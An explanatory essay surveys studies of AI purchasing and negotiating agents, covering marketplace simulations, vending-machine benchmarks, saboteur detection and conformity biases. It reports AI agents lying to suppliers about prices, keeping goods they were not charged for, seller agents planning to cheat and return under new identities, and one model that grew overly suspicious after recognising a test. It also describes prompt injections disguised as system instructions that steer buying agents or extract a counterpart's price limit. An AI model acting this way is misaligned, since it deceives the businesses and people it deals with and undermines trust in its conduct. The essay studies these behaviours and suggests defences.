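A purchasing agent can watch how a regular supplier behaves after a failure, but it may deal with an online seller only once. In that case, it has to judge the seller from a description, a few messages and an offer, all of which the seller wrote.

### How an agent marketplace works

In an agent marketplace, software represents both customers and businesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated one built at Microsoft. The table shows the steps of a purchase there and how a seller could mislead the buyer at each one.

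| Step | What the buying agent does | What a dishonest seller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Describes what it needs and gets a list of businesses | Put false awards, or commands aimed at the agent, in its description |
| Messages | Asks about stock, prices and features | Give false answers |
| Offer | Receives an itemised proposal | Promise something it hasn't checked it can deliver |
| Payment | Accepts one proposal and pays | Deliver something worse than it promised |

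The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order that missed any of these was worthless to the customer:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, served outdoors, so the value is $22. Paying $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating brings a gain of $12, while paying $9 at one without it brings a loss of $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all purchases.

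### Why more choice led to worse purchases

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when the agents started with the three best-matching businesses. When the agents had to search, the leading models still did better than a buyer that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the other requirements.

The agents made worse purchases when they saw longer lists of search results. As the list grew from three businesses to 100, welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the study, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash sent over 100 messages per customer, but its welfare fell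 from about 1,700 to 1,350.

A buyer that compared every offer would lose little from a longer list, because it could ignore the bad ones. Bansal and colleagues suspect that unsuitable businesses filled the agents' working memory and that the agents accepted offers too early. Suppose two of the first three businesses on a list are suitable, but only six of the first thirty. If the businesses answer in random order, an agent that writes to all of them and accepts the first offer will choose a suitable one two times in three with the short list, but only one time in five with the long one.

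### Fake awards and disguised commands

The researchers then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some invented awards or crowds of happy customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive used prompt injection, imitating a system instruction that told the buying agent which business to choose. In a stronger version, they also made up an emergency and accused rivals of crimes.

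| Model | Effect of false awards and popularity claims | Effect of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Small | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small | Some, from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | Some extra payments | Often took every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Clear rise in payments | Often took every payment |
| Qwen3-4b | Clear rise in payments | Often took every payment |

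A ninth model in the study, Qwen3-14b, completed too few purchases for anyone to judge its resistance.

A restaurant's claim that it won an award is weak evidence of quality on its own, because any restaurant can make one. The agent can look the award up on the awarding body's website. A disguised command is strong evidence that the owner is dishonest, because honest restaurants have almost no reason to write one.

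All the models in the table are at least a year old. Robinson and colleagues tested newer models on tasks that included choosing a listing in an online market, and malicious advice misled those models too.

### Taking the first offer

Even the models that resisted manipulation usually accepted whichever offer arrived first, which a dishonest seller could exploit. The table shows the shares Microsoft reported.

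| Model | Chose first offer | Chose second offer | Chose third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The least biased result was below that range. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a 4.5-fold advantage.

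The models clearly favored the first offer, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only 15 purchases. Sonnet would then have chosen the first offer 14 times and the third once, and switching one purchase from the first to the third would have cut the ratio from 14 to 6.5. In a related test of whether a business's place in the search results mattered, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical here, taking the first offer didn't harm those customers.

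It does harm when offers differ. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent wants 10,000 padded envelopes, and sellers' prices are spread evenly between $200 and $300. The first offer costs $250 on average, while the cheapest of three costs $225. If the agent already has an offer at price p that will stay open, the average saving from getting one more is

(p − 200)² / 200

Suppose sellers' prices are spread evenly between $200 and $300. If an agent's best offer so far is $250, one more offer will save it $12.50 on average. At $210, the average saving is 50 cents. If another offer costs the agent 50 cents in messages and delay, it should keep asking until it has a price of $210 or less. People often settle for the first acceptable offer because each enquiry takes up their time, but software can send ten at once for very little, so it has much less reason to settle.

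The calculation assumes that the agent knows the range of prices, but often it can learn this only from other offers. It often needs other offers to judge sellers' promises too. One seller's promise of delivery tomorrow may look ordinary until two others say that the envelopes are out of stock everywhere until next month. The agent then has a good reason to ask the first seller for proof. An agent that pays the first seller before hearing from the others misses this evidence.

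Taking the first offer can also favour careless sellers, since a seller that doesn't check its stock can answer before one that does. Suppose a quarter of sellers don't check, and they always answer before those that do. If three sellers reply, an agent that takes the first offer will buy from a careless one 58 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75³, the chance that at least one of the three is careless), compared with 25 per cent if it picked at random.

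### Sellers that lie about quality

The manipulation tests in Magentic Marketplace covered sellers' descriptions, not the products they delivered. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers that could deliver worse products than they advertised. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each seller chose whether to make good or poor products and whether to describe them truthfully. The marketplace fixed prices at $8 for products advertised as good and $3 for those advertised as poor.

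| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Good product, honestly described | $4 | $4 |
| Poor product, honestly described | $1 | $1 |
| Poor product, sold as good | $6 | −$4 |
| The same lie, after a successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

The last row applies only in a second version of the market, where sellers could attach a "warrant" to a product by putting down a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer that received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, lying about a product with a warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale whenever p is above one quarter.

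The table shows the average results of five runs of each version. Buyers could rate sellers in both.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and optional warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Before each round, the researchers also asked sellers about their plans. In the market with ratings only, every seller planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. About 63 per cent planned to return under a new identity, and 43 per cent planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before any ratings appeared. Lei and colleagues describe this as autonomous exploitation, since nobody told the sellers to cheat. But the researchers did tell them that their sole objective was profit and that they could advertise any quality.

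The sellers behaved better than they had planned to. After the first round, they offered only 10 to 13 poor products per round, although ten sellers intent on cheating at the end could have offered 90. They were also more honest than sellers that cared only about profit would have been. Those sellers would have lied every time, because buyers had so much money that they bought every product on sale, whatever its seller's rating.

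For the same reason, the experiment tests the sellers and provides little evidence of how well the buyers judged them. Everything offered for sale sold in both versions, so the increase in purchases in the second version must have come from sellers offering more products. Lei and colleagues suggest instead that buyers bought more because warrants made claims more credible.

Warrants work best when buyers insist on them. If buyers accept products without warrants, a seller can attach warrants only to the products it describes honestly and go on lying about the rest. If buyers refuse expensive products without a warrant, the seller gains nothing from those lies. An honest seller gets its deposit back, so it can meet this demand at little cost.

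The researchers also sent sellers messages about rising fees, debts or a price war. With warrants, false sales averaged zero under rising fees, one under debts and eight under the price war, close to the ten in the market with ratings only. The marketplace still fixed all prices, so the price war existed only in the messages, and the story alone may have made sellers less honest. All the runs with these messages had far fewer false sales than the 46 in the original market with ratings only, but sellers in these runs could also talk to each other, so it isn't clear what caused the drop.

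A warrant also requires someone to establish what the buyer received. In the simulation, this check was always accurate and cost $1. Where nobody can check, a marketplace may have to use something like the complaint-based penalty that Yang and colleagues designed.

### A year of running a vending machine

Unlike the buyers in these two markets, a model in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has to run a business, a simulated vending machine, for a year. It starts with $500, searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can. Reliable suppliers may also go out of business, so a good record doesn't guarantee the next delivery.

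The table shows average final balances from September 2026, rounded to the nearest $100. Some of them come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

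Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best model earned about a quarter of that. Andon Labs reports that the top models worked steadily all year and found good prices by haggling persistently or switching suppliers. A model's balance also depends on pricing and stock control, so a low score doesn't prove that it trusted the wrong suppliers.

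According to Futurism, Andon Labs thought GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and in one case paid before it had an order specification. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models but behaved better. A Backlist post by an Andon Labs co-founder says Anthropic's documentation listed weak resistance to hostile agents among the reasons for the lower earnings.

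Claude Fable 5.2 made the opposite mistake. It recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It suspected that its trading partners were fake and thought a supplier's closure was a trap. Its orders were all too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth.

Small orders limit how much a fraudulent supplier can steal, but they can cost more than they save. Suppose stock costs $1,000 in small orders and $800 in one large order, and a fraudulent supplier would take the $800 and deliver nothing. The buyer would then have to spend another $1,000 elsewhere. If the chance of fraud is x, the large order costs $800 + $1,000x on average, which is less than $1,000 as long as x is below 20 per cent. A small first order can help the buyer judge whether the chance of fraud is that low, but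 this evidence is useful only if the buyer is willing to place a large order later.

The models also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda but told another that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 also misquoted a rival's price, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't been charged for. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the model could see the true price or had plainly made the number up. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without ever lying. But the test scores only the final balance, so a supplier can't use the scores to tell which customers are honest.

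### From simulations to real purchases

Agents have also bought from real suppliers. In the first phase of Anthropic's office shop in 2025, Claude quickly found sellers of unusual items that employees asked for, but Anthropic concluded that Claude made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. This was a single shop with an older model, and finding a supplier is easier than judging whether one is reliable. The real trades in Project Deal were between colleagues, so they are weak evidence about manipulative sellers.

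Profits in a simulation may not carry over to a real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models start real businesses. Eight of the businesses it lists had each made between zero and four sales and lost between $18 and $503. These businesses had to find their own customers, whereas a simulated vending machine comes with customers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the models' skill at buying.

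Some lessons from the simulations should still hold in real markets. A real shopping agent also reads text that sellers wrote, so a seller can plant a command there just as it could in Magentic Marketplace. Large enough deposits should also deter lying. A developer can prevent an agent from taking the first offer by programming it to collect several before it can pay. Asking the user to approve each purchase, as Meta's assistant Muse does, is a poor substitute, because a user who sees only the chosen offer can't compare it with the ones the agent didn't wait for.

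The exact figures are much less likely to carry over to real markets. Sellers in Magentic Marketplace didn't learn from earlier sales, while a real seller could try a thousand descriptions and keep the one that fools the most agents. But real buyers often have protections that the simulated ones lacked, such as refunds from their card company.

The share of dishonest sellers will also differ between a test and a real market. Suppose 30 per cent of sellers in the test are frauds but only 2 per cent in the real market, and an agent notices a warning sign that is five times as common among frauds as among honest sellers. The chance that the seller is a fraud is then 68 per cent in the test but 9 per cent in the real market. An agent tuned to do well in the test would turn away many honest sellers in the real market, unless it started its estimate from the share of frauds there.

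## Negotiating with hostile or more capable agents

A buyer that distrusts a seller can often go to another. But in a negotiation among several parties, an agent may have to reach a deal even though another party wants the talks to fail. Spotting that party helps only if the agent then acts differently. An agent can also lose money to a counterpart that is honest but better at bargaining.

### Five parties and a hidden saboteur

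For *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues had the same five agents negotiate twenty projects in a row. In one, a company called SkyDrop Logistics wants permits for freight hubs in Chicago. It negotiates with the city's transport department, a neighbourhood coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They must settle five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each party has its own private scores for the options. SkyDrop gets 100 points from its ideal deal and 62 if the talks fail.

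The five parties take turns proposing a complete deal, for up to 15 rounds, and the other four vote on it. A deal fails only if at least two of them reject it. The safety board is a saboteur, secretly instructed to prevent any agreement while hiding this aim. It can't block a deal alone, and every project has at least seven deals that all four honest parties could accept.

Two of the honest parties are hard bargainers, instructed to reject a deal that is barely better than failure unless they have good evidence that the others won't offer more. The other two settle more readily. A second version of the experiment has only one hard bargainer.

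After each negotiation, every honest agent read the transcript and gave each of the others a trust score from 0 to 1. It took these scores into the next negotiation, but not the transcript. The researchers compared three ways of scoring:

- In the beta system, the model counts good and bad conduct, such as keeping a commitment or raising a new objection as soon as someone meets the old one. A program then turns the counts into a score.
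- With a rubric, the model rates five kinds of behaviour, such as how often a party helped to sink a deal that one more vote would have saved.
- In free-form scoring, the model chooses its own criteria.

An agent counts as detecting the saboteur if it scores the saboteur lower than every other party, which would happen a quarter of the time with random scores. By the fifth negotiation, the study's two main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, detected the saboteur in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments. The table shows averages over all twenty negotiations with two hard bargainers. The ranges cover agents with and without guidance on using the scores.

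| Scoring method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | Worst result among all six models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta system | 90–95% | 90–95% | 74% |
| Rubric | 74–77% | 96–97% | 54% |
| Free-form | 98% | 75–89% | 48% |

The beta system was never the best method for these two models, but it is the safest choice for anyone who doesn't know which method suits their model. Its worst result came from a version of Grok that didn't reason step by step.

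However, a Beta score alone would not distinguish the saboteur from a newcomer. The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 that every stranger starts with. The gap between the saboteur and the honest parties came mainly from the honest parties' scores rising, to an average of 0.75 to 0.80.

Free-form scores depended on which agent was judging. Among Grok agents with guidance, hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while the more flexible agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took its constant rejections as a sign that it was predictable and therefore reliable.

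### The trust-agreement gap

Trust scores alone did not significantly increase the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, for either model in either version. The researchers then added guidance, telling voters that a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best they could get, and telling proposers to satisfy all the other parties if one party's vote was already lost. The table shows how often the parties reached a deal with one hard bargainer.

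| What the honest agents received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Beta scores | 45.0% | 35.5% |
| Beta scores and guidance | 46.0% | 68.5% |
| Free-form scores | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Free-form scores and guidance | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Guidance, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 31.0% | 49.0% |
| Guidance, with random scores | 33.5% | 55.5% |

Grok's agreement rate was 23 percentage points higher with guidance than without trust scores, and 33 points higher than with beta scores alone. Gemini usually detected the saboteur more reliably under free-form scoring, but it gained less. With two hard bargainers, guidance and free-form scores raised Grok's agreement rate from 41.5 to 53.5 per cent, but no approach significantly changed Gemini's.

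The last two rows of the table are controls that test whether the guidance would have worked without real information about the saboteur. With every score fixed at 0.5, guided agents mostly reached fewer deals than agents with no scores. Random scores made no significant difference either, although Grok's deal rate was 10 points higher with them. Part of Grok's 23-point gain may have come from the guidance itself, but its rate was 13 points higher with real free-form scores than with random ones, a significant difference.

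Guidance worked mainly by changing how the agents used their scores, rather than by making the scores more accurate. The researchers tested this with a replay in which guided Grok agents received the scores that unguided agents had formed. With beta scores and one hard bargainer, the guided agents reached a deal 66.0 per cent of the time, almost as often as agents that had guidance throughout.

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of these scores the trust-agreement gap:

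gap = best agreement rate possible with the same model and scores − actual agreement rate

The best rate is the highest success rate that any instruction about using the scores could produce. Nobody can try every instruction, but the replay gives a minimum for this rate. With Grok's beta scores, the replay reached 66.0 per cent and the unguided negotiations 35.5 per cent, so the gap is at least 30.5 points. Since 64.5 per cent of the unguided negotiations failed, better use of the same scores would have prevented at least 47 per cent of the failures. The gap was at least 28 points for the rubric scores and 16.5 for the free-form scores. With two hard bargainers, the minimum gap was only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance.

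Guided agents reached a deal 49.0 per cent of the time even when every score was fixed at 0.5 and so gave no information about who the saboteur was. That is 13.5 points above the unguided rate. The other 17 points of the 30.5-point gain required informative scores.

In a separate test, starting every score at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised Grok's detection rate by 14 points but did not clearly change how often the parties reached a deal.

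### Voting down a good deal

The agents' private notes help explain the gap. In about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and two hard bargainers, and up to 48 per cent of Grok's, an honest party proposed a deal that every honest party could have accepted. It failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected it.

That hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. In one last-round vote, an agent noted that the safety board was untrustworthy and would probably reject the deal, "leading to the deal's failure regardless of my vote". The agent had correctly predicted the saboteur's rejection, but a deal survives one rejection, so the agent's own vote was decisive.

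Other agents held out for more. One had a deal worth 77 points from a proposer it trusted, but rejected it in the hope of one worth 92. If failure is worth 62 points, holding out pays only if the chance of getting the better deal is above

(77 − 62) / (92 − 62) = 50 per cent

Only about half of these negotiations ended in any deal at all, so the chance of getting that particular one was probably lower.

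Guidance made Grok's hard bargainers more likely to accept honest offers, and those that settled more often said they did so because the saboteur would keep blocking. Without trust scores, proposers tried to pass a deal without the saboteur's vote in at most 13 per cent of the proposals the researchers examined. This rose to 19–37 per cent with scores and 41–52 per cent with guidance. But Gemini's hard bargainers ignored or overrode their trust scores in 74–94 per cent of the votes that sank a deal. One trusted the proposer but reasoned that it was too early to assume the others had given all they could.

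Some of this stubbornness came from the instructions, which told hard bargainers to resist pressure and said they had walked away from deals before. The guidance also came close to explaining how to beat this particular saboteur. Two other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, had little to gain from it because, when they reasoned step by step, they reached a deal about 95 per cent of the time without any trust scores. There was also only one saboteur, and with two, the honest parties would have had to win one over to pass anything.

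A developer could avoid the voting mistake without relying on the model's judgment. Before each vote, a short program could list the parties likely to reject the deal and show the agent whether its vote would decide the result.

### Losing to an honest counterpart

When two agents bargain over a price, each dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses. A counterpart's skill at bargaining is therefore a risk, unlike its skill at cleaning a database. Suppose a seller would accept $30 for a used bookcase and a buyer would pay up to $70, so any price in between leaves both better off. A skilled seller might open at $80 and settle at $65, while a weak one might open at $45 and settle at $40. The buyer pays the skilled seller $25 more even though that seller never lied, so the buyer could check its reputation, credentials and past honesty and find nothing wrong.

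Anthropic measured this effect with real belongings in Project Deal, which it ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a $100 budget. Their agents then traded in four parallel markets. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The 186 deals that people carried out came from one of the all-Opus markets.

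In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, while the median price was only $12. Each person took part in about five deals in the market that counted, so at these rates a weaker agent would have cost them roughly $14 in worse prices.

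Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus opened the bidding for a lab-grown ruby at $60 and got $65 after several buyers competed for it. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and accepted $35 after the buyer bargained.

The disadvantaged people didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals scored 4.05 and Haiku's scored 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was responsible, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. A person who sees one reasonable price can't see the better one that another agent would have negotiated.

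Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its sales or prices. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, which makes the comparison fairly strong. But it could not randomise which deals took place, so some of the price difference may reflect Opus's skill at finding keen buyers and sellers rather than at haggling. The price gap could be wider in a less friendly market.

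### What a weaker model costs

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in simulated purchases of electronics, vehicles and property. Nine models played both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer knew its budget.

The researchers compared three weaker models with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1. Facing a strong seller, a weak buyer paid 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong buyer did. A weak seller facing a strong buyer got 7 to 14 per cent less than a strong seller did. These percentages refer to the sale price, so a seller's profit falls by a larger percentage. If goods cost a shop $70 and normally sell for $100, a 14 per cent lower price cuts its profit by nearly half. The average payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so property probably dominates the results.

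The choice of seller model affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer model. The discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

Weak agents also made mistakes that hurt their own users. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for o3. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 for a user who had hoped to spend $500. Some buyer agents told the seller their budget early on, despite instructions to avoid this. The seller then aimed for that figure, and the buyer sometimes paid more than the retail price.

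Even when agents stayed within their budgets, a larger budget made them bargain less. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points lower at the most generous budgets than at the tightest. A principal should therefore give its agent a target price as well as a limit, since an agent that knows only the limit may treat any price below it as good enough.

Newer models make fewer such mistakes. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, mid-range models in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest in none. A program that calculates the profit before the agent signs would catch these errors in any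 model.

### Does the stronger model always win?

Liang and Xu found that stronger models increased the total gain from a deal, but didn't always get more of it. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen sellers apparently conceded too much. Against top models from other companies, Qwen's best model kept only 27 per cent as a seller, while Google's kept 48 per cent as a seller and 67 per cent as a buyer.

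Among one company's models, the stronger one had an edge. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the gain and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so it can't show whether the stronger model would also win against another company's model.

Other studies disagree about how much a model's strength matters. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that stronger models consistently earned more from weaker ones, although each model kept its own style. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with human negotiators and found that more capable models did not negotiate better. A model's general ability is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will bargain, especially when the two sides use different companies' models. A firm can learn more by running its own agent against the models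 its suppliers are likely to use, once as the buyer and once as the seller.

Some of the advantage comes from an agent's prompt rather than its model. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the prompts told both agents how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. These figures explained 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split. A firm can tell its agent to be more patient than the firm is, which may win it a better share, but if both sides do this, the talks take longer. The agents took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers, and under the experiment's assumptions the delay reduced the possible gain by 21 to 34 per cent.

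*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested negotiations in which buyers knew less than their suppliers. Suppliers often used this advantage to open with higher prices and concede less. In one set of trials, a moderate difference in information almost eliminated agreements, so suppliers lost out too. The experiment ran each setting only three times, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

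### Warm and dominant agents

An agent's manner also affects what it gets from a negotiation. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job offer. A later version of the study, which Liang and Xu cite, covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 people.

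The researchers used GPT-4.5 to rate each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). An agent could have both. Warm agents earned less per deal but more overall, because they reached more deals. Dominant agents earned more per deal and caused more deadlocks.

Suppose a warm agent closes 90 per cent of its negotiations and gains $45 from each deal, while a dominant one gains $55 from each deal. The warm agent averages $40.50 per negotiation, so the dominant agent does better only if it closes more than about 74 per cent. An agent should therefore be warmer when a failed negotiation would be expensive, and can be tougher when it has many other potential partners.

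Later work shows the same trade-off between closing deals and profiting from them. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in about two rounds and scored 0.55 for the surplus it obtained, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared language models with 216 people and with purpose-built statistical agents. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive offers, even though the other players often rejected those offers.

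Warmth is poor evidence that an agent means well. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents that competed in negotiations. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at both, and an agent negotiating with it would have seen only a sympathetic listener.

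The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. It also covered only single encounters, so an exploited agent couldn't retaliate. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

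"Inject+Voss", one of the most successful agents at winning value for itself, used prompt injection. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking its counterpart to list three offers, from its opening bid to its best and final one. It promised that the answers would stay hidden. Once it knew the counterpart's limit, it questioned every offer that fell short of that limit. It ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left on its counterparts.

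Telling an agent to keep its price limit secret is weak protection. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers revealed their budgets despite such a warning. It is safer to leave the limit out of the negotiating agent's prompt. The agent gets a target price instead, and a separate program that the counterpart can't talk to blocks any deal beyond the limit. A counterpart that tricks the agent can then learn only the target.

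## Why agents trust too much or too little

A negotiating agent trusts too much if it tells a friendly stranger its price limit, and may trust too little if it rejects a good deal from an honest partner. Some of these errors are random. Others come from biases, which consistently push an agent's trust in one direction, even when the evidence doesn't justify it.

### Yielding to a majority

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested how often models abandon their own answer when seven peers all give the same wrong one. They used 12 open-weight models and nine sets of questions, from comparing line lengths to multi-step logic. The models switched to the majority's answer 13.3 per cent of the time.

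Yielding to other agents can be reasonable. Suppose seven peers work independently on a question with four options, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If they all choose B, that result is about 37,000 (4.5⁷) times as likely when B is right as when A is right, so an agent that prefers A should normally yield. The agent goes wrong if it treats dependent peers as independent or gives weight to something unrelated to accuracy.

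The researchers tested for the second mistake by telling the models which group they and their peers belonged to. The table shows how often the models then yielded.

| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

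The models yielded nearly four times as often to peers of their own colour as to peers of the other colour, although colour is no evidence of who is right. They also yielded more often to peers from their own model family than to peers from the other family. They should do the reverse, because peers from a model's own family tend to share its errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Chance could explain the rise from 13.3 to 16.4 per cent for a model's own family, but not the fall to 6.9 per cent for the other family. The other family was always GPT, however, so the fall may partly reflect how these models respond to GPT in particular.

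People find it much easier to resist a majority when they have one ally. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, a single correct ally cut yielding from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, a correct ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference to a model. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct ally from the other group raised yielding to 21.4 per cent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites conflicting work in which one correct dissenter sharply reduced yielding. That work also traced peer pressure to the middle layers' attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input.

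Training can teach a model to copy its peers. Zhou and colleagues rewarded small models for right answers in a setting where one of two peers was always right, so copying often earned the reward. They then made both peers wrong. One model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 86.5 to 48.7 per cent when it could read the peers' reasoning, and from 73.0 to 5.4 per cent when it saw only their answers. The same model scored 64.9 per cent after training without any peers.

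Reading peers' reasoning corrects some mistakes and introduces others. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 answers that agents changed only after seeing their peers' full reasoning. Thirty per cent went from wrong to right, 34 per cent from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Agents are most likely to drop a right answer when no peer shares it, according to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025).

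### Deference to rank and confidence

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models medical exam questions with a hint that endorsed a wrong answer. Only the hint's supposed source varied, from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. On questions the models had got right without a hint, attributing the hint to the student had almost no effect. Attributing it to the physician cut accuracy to 15 per cent for Llama, 29 per cent for Qwen and 34 per cent for Gemma.

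The models mostly deferred to hints attributed to a physician, though they had no way to verify the title. Deferring to a real physician could be sensible. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, a physician is right 90 per cent of the time and they choose different answers out of four, the physician's answer is six times as likely to be right. But if four in five hints attributed to physicians come from impostors who always push a wrong answer, the model's own answer is nearly seven times as likely to be right as the one in the hint.

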